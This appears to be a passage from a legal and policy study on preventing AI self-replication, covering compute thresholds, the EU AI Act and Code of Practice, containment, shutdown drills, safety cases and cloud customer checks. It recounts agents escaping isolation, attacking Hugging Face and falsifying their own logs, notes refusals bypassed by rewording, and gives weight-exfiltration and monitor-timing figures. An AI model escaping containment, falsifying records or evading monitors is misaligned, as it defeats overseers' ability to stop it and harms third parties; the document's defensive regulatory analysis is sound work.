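A fixed computation threshold also lets through increasingly capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in three years. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford training runs above the threshold, so it will also catch some harmless models.

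*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how an American law on home recording failed in this way. Congress wrote the law in 1992 expecting digital tape recorders to become common, and excluded recordings on computer hard drives from its definition. When the record industry sued the maker of an early mp3 player, the court held that the law did not cover the device. The article recommends reviewing such rules often and stating their purpose in the text. A licensing law could state that its purpose is to prevent AI systems from escaping and replicating, which would help a court interpret a threshold that no longer fits.

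The regulator also needs a quick way to change the threshold. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. Requiring approval protects companies from arbitrary changes, but several generations of models may be released before Congress acts. A better arrangement would let the regulator lower the threshold immediately for a limited period and let the legislature cancel the change.

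### Whether supervision could replace a licence

A state that dislikes licensing could copy the EU's rule for laboratories. A company would have to notify the regulator 45 days before a training run, and could begin if the regulator had not objected. Inspectors would have access throughout, and the regulator could halt the run at any time. The state could stop anything it could stop under a licensing system, and a court would probably accept this system as equivalent. Because the Commission lets states choose the form of authorisation, it might even satisfy Article 6.

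The two systems differ when the regulator does nothing. Suppose an office with enough staff to examine four applications in 45 days receives ten. Under the notice system, the other six runs begin unexamined, while under a licence they wait. The delay costs the companies money and creates pressure to approve the runs unread, but nothing dangerous starts by default. Unexamined runs would also expose the state to the charge that its supervision was only a formality.

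The default should therefore depend on the danger. Registration would be enough for runs between 10^24 and 10^25 operations if the regulator could call in any model for testing and order a company to stop. Above 10^25, or after a model has replicated in a test, the company should wait for express permission. A state could reasonably choose registration for larger runs too if its regulator had enough staff to examine every run in time. The state should keep records to show this.

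## Measuring national rules against the EU's

The European Union requires companies to give notice of large training runs but does not make them wait for permission. Its AI Act is probably the most detailed binding law on frontier models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. Lawyers in other countries will be tempted to use both as a benchmark, because the ICJ lists international standards among the elements of due diligence.

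### How a model comes under the rules

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of the AI Act's classification rule, a model enters this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it is equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can make its decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

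The second route could in theory cover a small model that had replicated in a test, such as Qwen3.6-27B. But the Commission would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, which is hard to show for a small model with one dangerous skill. Because the EU's class depends on how a model compares with the frontier, it could leave out a model that is dangerous because it can replicate.

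A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* imposes four duties on the provider, the company that puts the model on the market under its own name:

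- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from developing the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has fully enforced them only since August 2026. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its lighter obligations unless they pose a systemic risk.

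Somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. For Qwen3.6-27B that would be about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove its safety training. The rule exempts thousands of harmless businesses, but it also exempts the person most likely to release a replicating agent on purpose.

### Loss of control and replication in the Code

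Companies may rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with Article 55 until an official European standard replaces the code. Its safety chapter, written by independent experts, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication among the possible causes. Every signatory must assess the risk of loss of control, along with the risks of large-scale cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

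Self-replication appears again in a list of 14 capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. The same item covers self-improvement and a model's ability to modify the environment it runs in.

The Code does not prescribe a replication test or a maximum score. A signatory could try to assess loss of control by testing only for deception, and never test whether its model can copy itself. That would be hard to defend, because the Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, and researchers have published replication tests since 2025. A national law could remove the doubt by requiring a test of each step of replication.

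Each signatory also decides how much risk to accept. It must divide the risk of loss of control into measurable tiers that refer to the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It must justify these tiers and add a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the safeguards fail or the model improves.

### One model from notification to release

Suppose a French company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission and signs the Code. Within four weeks of the notification it must complete a safety framework, and within another five business days it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

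In its framework, the company puts a model in tier 1 if it can sometimes make a working copy of itself on a lightly defended server. A model that succeeds in more than half of its attempts belongs in tier 2, and one that succeeds on a well-defended network belongs in tier 3. The company considers tier 1 acceptable but not tier 2.

The company runs short automated tests at set points during training. In one test, the model makes a working copy of itself in 8 of 20 attempts. The company should then investigate further, and whatever the result, it must complete a full assessment before release. The testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must be at least as skilled at drawing out its abilities as a likely criminal. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most such evaluations.

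**Acceptance.** If the full assessment gives the same result, the success rate is 40%, which is below the company's limit of 50%. With only 20 attempts, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. That range includes the limit, so a sensible safety margin would put the model in tier 2. A competitor with a limit of 80% could have accepted the same model, while one with a limit of 10% would have rejected it. All three companies could claim to follow the Code if they could justify their limits.

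Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, for example by restricting the release or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The company trains the model to refuse requests to copy itself, and must test whether this safeguard withstands attacks. It would probably find the safeguard inadequate, since Air and colleagues often got past a Qwen model's refusals by rewording the task. The company therefore limits access to vetted customers and prevents the model from opening cloud accounts.

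**Security of the weights.** The company must guard against outside attackers and insiders. The Code describes the outside attackers as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and it counts a model that tries to take its own weights as an insider. The company keeps a register of every copy of the weights, encrypts them in storage, and runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it should not be able to reach other machines. It can also limit how fast data leaves the system. If the weights occupy one terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out takes

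$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{5}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

That gives the security team almost four months to notice. A foreign intelligence service could do more than ten professionals with €1 million could, but the Code requires protection against it only if it counts as one of the "other expected threat actors", which it probably should for any company at the frontier.

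An independent evaluator must normally test the model as well. Under the Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator while the two shared a business group, might not qualify. The company may do without an outside evaluator if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

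**Release.** The company writes a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the company's interpretation. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release and need not approve it first. The company must update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless the model's abilities have not changed or the company is about to release a better one.

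If the company publishes the weights instead, its duty under the Code to protect them ends, which makes sense because anyone can then download them. The company must judge the risk acceptable before publishing, but it can't withdraw the model if that judgment was wrong.

A less sensible exemption removes all the Code's security measures, including the sandbox, for any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This is reasonable for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model, but an agent that escapes adds to the number of copies in circulation even if a better model is free to download. Some published models can already copy themselves, so a regulator should not assume that a model is safe because it is weaker than a published one. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for these models if they pose a systemic risk, but it does not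 define "adequate".

### Who has signed, and what follows from refusing

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, the part relevant to replication. Meta had announced it would not sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, were also absent.

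A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory if it sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. It must prove its compliance another way, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the Code adds that such a company may face more requests for information and for access to test its models. For signatories, the Commission instead concentrates on whether they follow the Code.

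Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years and invites them to sign any updated version, so a company might leave when the text becomes stricter. It would then have to justify doing less than the companies that stayed.

There is little evidence yet of how well companies comply. During the first year, the Commission treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not implemented everything. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the AI Office and the signatories were still discussing how to implement specific safety measures.

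### Models that stay inside the company

The EU rules are least certain for models that a company uses but does not sell. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, concludes that the Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the question as open and sets out arguments on both sides.

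The best argument for covering internal use starts from the Act's recital 97. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act defines putting a system into service to include a company's own use in the EU, so a coding agent that only the company's Paris staff used might be covered.

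However, Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This would not cover a model that also drafted contracts for the legal department, but it might cover one used only to help design its successor, a use that Pistillo singles out as potentially concerning. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market when it is essential to a product for other people or affects individuals' rights, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

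Even when a company intends to sell the model, the protection may come late. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The Code covers such a model throughout its life, including development, but requires the full assessment only before release unless earlier results call for one. A test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face could therefore take place before the company had completed a full assessment. Such a test could also fall within the exclusion for testing.

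This gap affects the period when the home state has the most control over a model. A national law could close it by applying the duties from the start of any training run above the threshold, whether or not the company sells the model. California's law already refers explicitly to risks from internal use.

### The EU regime against the seven questions

| Question | What the EU rules provide | Result |
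|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment and precaution | Tests during development and a full assessment before release; the Code recognises the precautionary principle | Mostly meets it, but late for internal use |
| 2. Binding rules for every operator | Article 55 binds all providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Partly: omits many smaller models and people who modify published ones |
| 3. Permission | Notification of the training run; no approval before training or release | Falls short |
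| 4. Supervision and enforcement | The Commission can investigate and fine | Adequate on paper, with a short record |
| 5. Strictness | Measures must be state of the art, but providers set their own acceptance levels | Uncertain |
| 6. Duration and review | Six-monthly reports, yearly reviews of frameworks, a review of the Code every two years | Meets it |
| 7. Warning other states | Companies report to the AI Office and national authorities in the EU | Falls short outside the EU |

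Combining a binding law with a voluntary code answers much of the Seabed Disputes Chamber's objection to private arrangements. A company that leaves the Code is still bound by Article 55, and the Commission has its own powers to investigate and punish. The rules on review are also good, because companies must revisit their frameworks after serious incidents and near misses, and the Commission must change the compute threshold when technology makes it necessary.

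Letting companies set their own acceptance levels is harder to justify. The best defence comes from Schuett and colleagues, who argue that safety practices are still immature and developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so their approach depends on close oversight. The AI Office can provide that oversight only if it challenges weak limits, which a common minimum would make easier. The Commission could, for example, declare that no company may accept a model that regularly copies itself through lightly defended servers, unless independent tests show that its safeguards hold.

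Due diligence probably does not require a state to license every large training run, so whether an authority can stop a particular dangerous run matters more in law than whether the company needed prior permission. Measure 4.2 requires the company to stop when the risk becomes unacceptable, but lets the company decide when that is. If the Act does not cover a model until its release, the Commission's powers over it before then are doubtful.

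Another weakness is that the Act's purpose is narrower than the duty to prevent, which also protects states outside the EU. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks at the level of the EU, and the definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market. If a French developer's model endangered only people in Brazil, a strict reading might not cover the risk. Replication is unlikely to endanger Brazil alone, because copies that can cross borders would probably threaten the EU as well. But neither Article 55 nor the Code requires anyone to warn Brazil, and the article's confidentiality rules for company information could slow a warning. France would remain responsible under international law for its own failure to act, so it should arrange to share warnings with governments outside the EU.

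The regime's link to the market also limits its reach. The regime covers American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, which is more than most national laws are meant to cover. But a developer that avoids the European market has no duties under Article 55, even though copies of its model could still run on European servers.

### Whether the EU's rules are a standard for other states

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations. Siméon Campos's talk *The EU Code of Practice* goes further and presents the Code as a step towards a global standard. The Future of Life Institute (2025) has already compared the Code's measures with the safety frameworks of five companies, including Meta, which refused to sign the Code. The Code can clearly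 be used as a yardstick outside Europe, but its use by researchers and campaigners cannot create customary law, because only states can do that.

The ICJ has been cautious about regional rules. In the *Asylum* case (1950), Colombia relied on a Latin American custom to shelter a Peruvian politician in its embassy. The Court held that Colombia had not proved the custom and, even if some states in the region followed it, could not use it against Peru, which had rejected it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the Court refused to apply a treaty's rule on sea boundaries to West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. For a new customary rule to form quickly, the Court required "extensive and virtually uniform" practice, including by the states the rule particularly affected. On AI, those states include the United States and China, and neither has adopted anything like Article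 55 at the national level.

The EU did not claim to state international law either. The Code's stated aim is to improve the EU's internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Governments outside the EU had no vote on the Act, so it would be strange if they broke international law simply by regulating differently.

A claimant's better argument is that the EU rules are factual evidence of which precautions were reasonable, a question a court must decide under the existing general duty of due diligence. The rules show that a precaution is known, affordable and compatible with running an AI company. This argument does not depend on custom, and the ICJ's expectation that states use readily available technology supports it. On this approach, a state may choose other measures but needs a reason if they are clearly weaker than the EU's.

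The evidence is stronger for some measures than for others. Like the EU, California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, and South Korea requires risk assessment and monitoring of safety incidents. Agreement between three legal systems, together with the signatures of most leading American developers, makes these precautions difficult to dismiss as European preferences. The three systems do not agree on the compute threshold, which is 10^26 operations in California and South Korea, ten times the EU's figure.

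Suppose a developer outside the EU keeps no record of where its weights are stored. An agent copies the weights out, and the copies attack hospitals in a neighbouring country. The neighbour could show that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all agreed to keep such a record, and that keeping one costs little compared with training a frontier model. The developer's government would have to explain why it had not required one. If the neighbour complained instead that the government's compute threshold was higher than the EU's, the government could reasonably answer that states have not agreed on a number.

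## Requiring containment and a way to shut systems down

A developer can be sure of shutting its model down only if it knows where all the weights are. A shutdown order works by cutting power to particular machines or blocking the model on them, so it affects only copies that somebody can find and control. OpenAI could still stop its agents in July 2026 because their weights had stayed on its own machines.

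### Why containment has to come first

Even a small gap in a company's records can defeat a shutdown. Suppose a developer has 200 copies of a model and each has a 99% chance, independently of the others, of appearing in its records. The chance that the records are complete is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

A shutdown based on those records would miss at least one copy in about 87% of cases. A law that requires a means of shutdown should therefore also require an inventory of copies.

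Even with a complete inventory, a copy can leave before anyone reacts. If the weights occupy one terabyte and the connection carries one gigabyte a second, a full copy can leave in about 17 minutes. A monitor that takes 30 minutes to raise an alert would be too slow, however quickly the shutdown follows. If the developer limits the connection to 100 kilobytes a second, less than 0.02% of the weights can leave in those 30 minutes.

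The same limit protects a small model much less. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 54 gigabytes, and copying it out would take about six days, compared with almost four months for the larger one. The law should therefore set a minimum time for copying out a whole model and let the developer work out the speed limit.

California's legislature tried to impose a shutdown duty in 2024. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a large model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy "controlled by a developer". The governor vetoed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

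Limiting the shutdown duty to controlled copies was realistic, because nobody can switch off a machine they have no power over, but the duty stopped applying once a copy escaped. The bill partly covered this gap by requiring protection against sophisticated attackers before training began and by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models. It did not require a register of copies or a practice shutdown, and it set no time limit for "promptly", so an auditor would have had little to measure.

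SB 1047 also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital relies on a model to schedule emergency surgery, for example, the person in charge may hesitate to shut it down. A law can make the decision easier by requiring such users to keep a fallback that works without the model.

### What the law can require at each stage

The measures should become stricter as a model becomes more capable. A model that fails every replication test might need only an ordinary restricted network. One that regularly copies itself onto lightly defended servers should run on machines with no route to the public internet.

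| Stage | Connections and credentials | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No live internet; credentials only for the training machines | Automatic pause after an unresolved alert |
| Internal testing | Separate machines for each dangerous test; dummy credentials and targets | A person on duty throughout the test |
| Internal use | Access only to what a task needs; credentials that expire with the task | A central stop for every team |
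| Release | Limits on what customers can connect to the model | Withdrawal of the service; impossible once the weights are public |

Some of this is already industry practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company relies most on isolation during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on other controls once employees and customers give the model wider access.

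Internal testing probably needs the closest attention, because testers may remove a model's safeguards and set it dangerous tasks. In its report on the July incident, OpenAI concluded that guardrails it already used in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had not applied those guardrails to its own tests, which were more dangerous than the products. A law that applies only once a model is released would let developers repeat that mistake.

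Internal use is also easy to miss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers released models but internal ones only in some cases. A new law should therefore explicitly include internal use.

The EU's Code already requires signatories to protect model weights from thieves, insiders and the model itself. A national law could make the main measures compulsory: encrypted storage, a register of copies, two-person approval for each new copy, and network limits that make copying the weights out take at least a set time. It could also make developers liable for the consequences of poor security, including damage done by copies of stolen weights. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a similar rule for nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to take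 adequate security measures.

**Independent logs.** Some of the agents in the July attack falsified their own records, so the law should not rely on logs that an agent can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing transcripts in a form that nobody can overwrite. The law should also require a separate system to record what the agent did, because secure storage does not prevent an agent from making a false entry in the first place.

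McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that an AI system is under control only if somebody can notice serious trouble, object, halt the system and undo the decision, and would personally lose something by failing to act. Financial regulation offers a precedent. Securities firms must name the people who supervise their automated systems, according to National Law Review, which also suggests that a senior person with authority to pause an AI system should be accountable for its conduct.

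OpenAI has proposed something similar. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each training run, and any one of them could veto it. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for safety in their performance reviews. Letting one manager veto a run is better than requiring a committee to agree before stopping it, but all the managers work for a company that loses money when a run stops. McKee therefore also wants a supervisor with the authority to stop the system, and a regulator could take that role.

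**Rehearsed shutdown.** OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, combines an inventory with a means of stopping models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job receives an identification number from the central system.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If a person or a monitor withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.
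4. If the central system fails, every request is refused until it recovers.

The last feature is the most important for a regulator, because an attack that disables the central system stops the models too. But the system covers only research, and OpenAI relies on separate arrangements to withdraw its public services. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the system can stop only models that run through it, so the company keeps checking for models that run outside it. The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to intervene, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results.

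A law should let the regulator order unannounced practice shutdowns and time them from the first sign of trouble. If an alert takes half an hour to reach a person who then spends an hour looking for a manager, the shutdown takes more than 90 minutes, even if the final step takes only 35 seconds.

### Three ways to write the rule

A list of prescribed controls specifies exactly what the developer must install. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon, and a company cannot claim it misunderstood. This approach suits a small regulator and measures that every developer needs, such as a register of copies.

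A company can install every measure on the list and still be unsafe. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in isolated environments in July, so under a rule that required only isolation, the company might have counted as compliant until the agents got out. OpenAI now accepts that isolation alone is not enough for highly capable models. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar failure in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when nuclear companies and officials followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts about safety.

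**A performance standard** sets the required result and lets the developer choose the method. National Law Review favours this approach because technical rules quickly become outdated as the technology changes. The law would forbid certain outcomes, such as a system leaving its permitted environment or entering other systems without authorisation, and each company would show how it prevents them.

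Such a standard can also require more than the industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owners negligent because their boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer could also be negligent for running dangerous tests without a cheap monitor, even if its competitors ran them without one.

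But a performance standard is hard to check before something goes wrong. If a company runs *n* independent trials without an escape, the highest escape rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 would end in an escape, the company would need about 30,000 trials without one. Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. If a breach of the rule becomes visible only when a copy escapes, enforcement comes too late to prevent replication.

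A **safety case** is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to run in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to AI developers, who would have to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

A developer might claim that its model cannot copy itself out before someone stops it. It would support the claim with evidence that isolation holds, that monitors raise an alert within 30 minutes, that copying out the weights would take 30 days, and that the shutdown reaches every copy. An outside reviewer could then look for a flaw that undermines several of these points at once, which a list of controls would not reveal. If isolation fails in 1% of runs and monitoring misses 5% of those failures, the chance of an undetected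 failure is 0.05% when the two are independent, but it could be as high as 1% when the same flaw disables both.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor. Its guidelines cover only that kind of training, not internal use or release. By November, however, according to Raj, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

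OpenAI went further on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that it wants all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The most important details for a state's duty to prevent harm are how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, and *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) points out that the proposal leaves both open.

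Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement, without an agreed method, while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects that regulators would end up officially approving dangerous work, and warns that they might favour some companies over others. He also thinks blocking only dangerous deployments would come too late, and would prefer immediate limits on AI research.

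The objection about timing is weaker against OpenAI's September proposal because it applies during training. The objection about judgement is harder to answer. A licensing authority can refuse any case that fails to convince it, but if the science is as immature as Westover says, an honest authority would have to refuse many of the most capable models and would face heavy pressure to license them.

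The best rule probably combines the three approaches. Every developer would have to apply a few prescribed controls and show in a safety case that they are enough for its particular model. A performance standard would let a court hold a developer responsible if it overlooked an obvious danger.

Existing law does not require the combination of containment and a shutdown system, and no court has considered containment of AI. But Control Room is some evidence that a large developer can build a central inventory and shutdown system. If a court applied the ICJ's expectation about readily available technology to AI, a government that required neither containment nor a shutdown system would need a good reason.

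### A model clause

In the following draft, a covered model is one that exceeds the licensing threshold or has replicated in an official test.

1. The developer must isolate a covered model in proportion to its latest test results. During training and testing, the model may have no connection to the public internet and no working credentials for outside systems, unless the authority approves an exception.
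2. The developer must keep a current register of every copy of the weights under its control. During training and testing, a complete copy must take at least 30 days to leave the registered machines over any network.
3. The developer must monitor the model's actions continuously and keep a record that neither the model nor the team running it can alter.
4. The developer must name at least two people, one of them outside the team, who can each stop any run alone. A run must stop automatically if nobody resolves a serious alert within 30 minutes.
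5. The developer must be able to stop every registered copy within five minutes of a decision. It must demonstrate this at least every three months, in a drill that the authority orders without notice.
6. Before training, internal testing, internal use and release, the developer must submit a safety case and wait for the authority to accept it. A breach of isolation suspends the acceptance.

On the facts of July 2026, OpenAI would have broken paragraph 1 as soon as its agents reached the internet without approval, before they had harmed anyone. It would probably have complied with the time limit in paragraph 2, because no public account shows the weights leaving its machines.

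Without paragraph 3, the breach could have gone unnoticed for more than a week. National Law Review reports that the developer did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI contacted the company that day, but OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

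Continuous monitoring would probably have revealed the breach much sooner. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Under paragraph 4, the run would have stopped within another half hour if nobody had resolved the alert.

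The replay took place under favourable conditions, because OpenAI ran it and already knew what the agents had done. A real incident in September is more persuasive. When a model in training reached the internet, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But that incident involved one agent, and hundreds acting together might be harder to follow.

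It is less certain that paragraph 6 would have prevented the July test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. If those signs included a breach of isolation, the acceptance of the safety case would have lapsed and the test could not have gone ahead without a new one. If not, a reviewer might have approved a case that relied on isolation, especially if nobody had asked what would happen when it failed.

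The clause would have been much less effective if an agent had copied the weights to a rented server. Even if the developer had stopped every copy in its register within five minutes, the escaped copy would have kept running. Only the company that owned the server, or a government with power over that company, could have shut that copy down.

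## Making cloud providers check their customers

An AI copy that has escaped its developer still needs somebody's machines to run on. Most software costs almost nothing to run once copied, but a large language model needs a great deal of computation. Hyperdimensional calls this need the only limit on replication built into the technology itself. Unless a copy steals computing power or has a human sponsor, it must rent a machine from a cloud provider and keep paying for it.

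Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the advantage of regulating cloud computing over chip sales is that a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. A provider can cut off a server in minutes, but it has no reason to suspend an escaped copy of an AI that looks like any other paying customer.

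Know-your-customer rules come from banking. Mayer Brown (2024) traces the American version to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which Congress required banks to collect and verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar duties for cloud providers. The proposal has not become law, but the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) is detailed enough for another country to adapt.

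### How the checks work

Suppose a new company asks to rent a server with eight AI chips. A provider that followed the 2024 proposal, with a few additions, would take these steps.

1. Identify the customer. The provider records the company's name, address, email, telephone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet. It also logs the internet addresses from which the customer manages the account.
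2. Find the real owner. The company must name every person who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. Five partners with 20% each would escape the ownership test, so the test of control is important.
3. Verify both before opening the account. The provider may use documents, other methods or a combination. If it still cannot form a reasonable belief about who the customer is, it needs a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing the account.
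4. Set a trigger for closer checks. In the proposal, the trigger was a foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyber-attacks.
5. Watch for warning signs, such as doubtful identity documents, unusual activity on the account, or complaints from victims and the police.
6. Report to the government when a customer reaches the trigger or seems to be misusing the service.
7. Suspend the account. A rule against replication should also make the provider preserve the contents of the server, which may show where the copy came from and what other copies it started.
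8. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. American banks must keep theirs for five.

The proposal would need two changes to work against replication. First, it should cover American customers. It exempts those with only American owners because it was meant to stop foreign hackers, but a copy has no nationality, and an American who deliberately released one could rent servers without any of these checks. Second, it should require providers both to check identities and to run a good programme to detect abuse. The proposal lets providers with such a programme earn an exemption from the identity checks. Both are needed because a copy with a stolen identity will pass the identity check, and the provider can then detect it only by its behaviour.

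### Unlicensed training and running copies

A government might use these rules to find a company training a frontier model without a licence, or to find an escaped copy that is already running. The company's orders would be enormous and the copy's small.

Early proposals concentrated on training. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would identify frontier development and spare everyone else as far as possible. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, recommended checks on customers who use large amounts of computing power. This works well for training because the orders are so conspicuous. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^25 operations takes

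$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 6.9\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

Renting 7 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each would cost about $14 million. It would be reasonable to require customers to register once they use 700,000 chip-hours a year, which is enough for a run of about 10^24 operations. The provider would have to add up the use of linked accounts, because a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold by dividing the work among ten accounts.

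A running copy needs far less. Consider a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each. The weights occupy 1.05 terabytes, and a server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1.128 terabytes of memory:

$$\frac{1.05 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{8 \times 141 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}} \approx 0.93$$

The weights nearly fill the server, leaving 78 gigabytes for the text that the model is working on. The copy would run, but it could handle only a limited number of tasks at once. At the same assumed price, the server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. It uses about 70,000 chip-hours a year, a tenth of the training trigger.

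| What the customer runs | Chips | Rent per day at $2 per chip-hour | Chip-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model with 27 billion parameters | 1 | $48 | 8,760 |
| One copy of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters | 8 | $384 | 70,080 |
| 100 copies of the larger model | 800 | $38,400 | 7 million |
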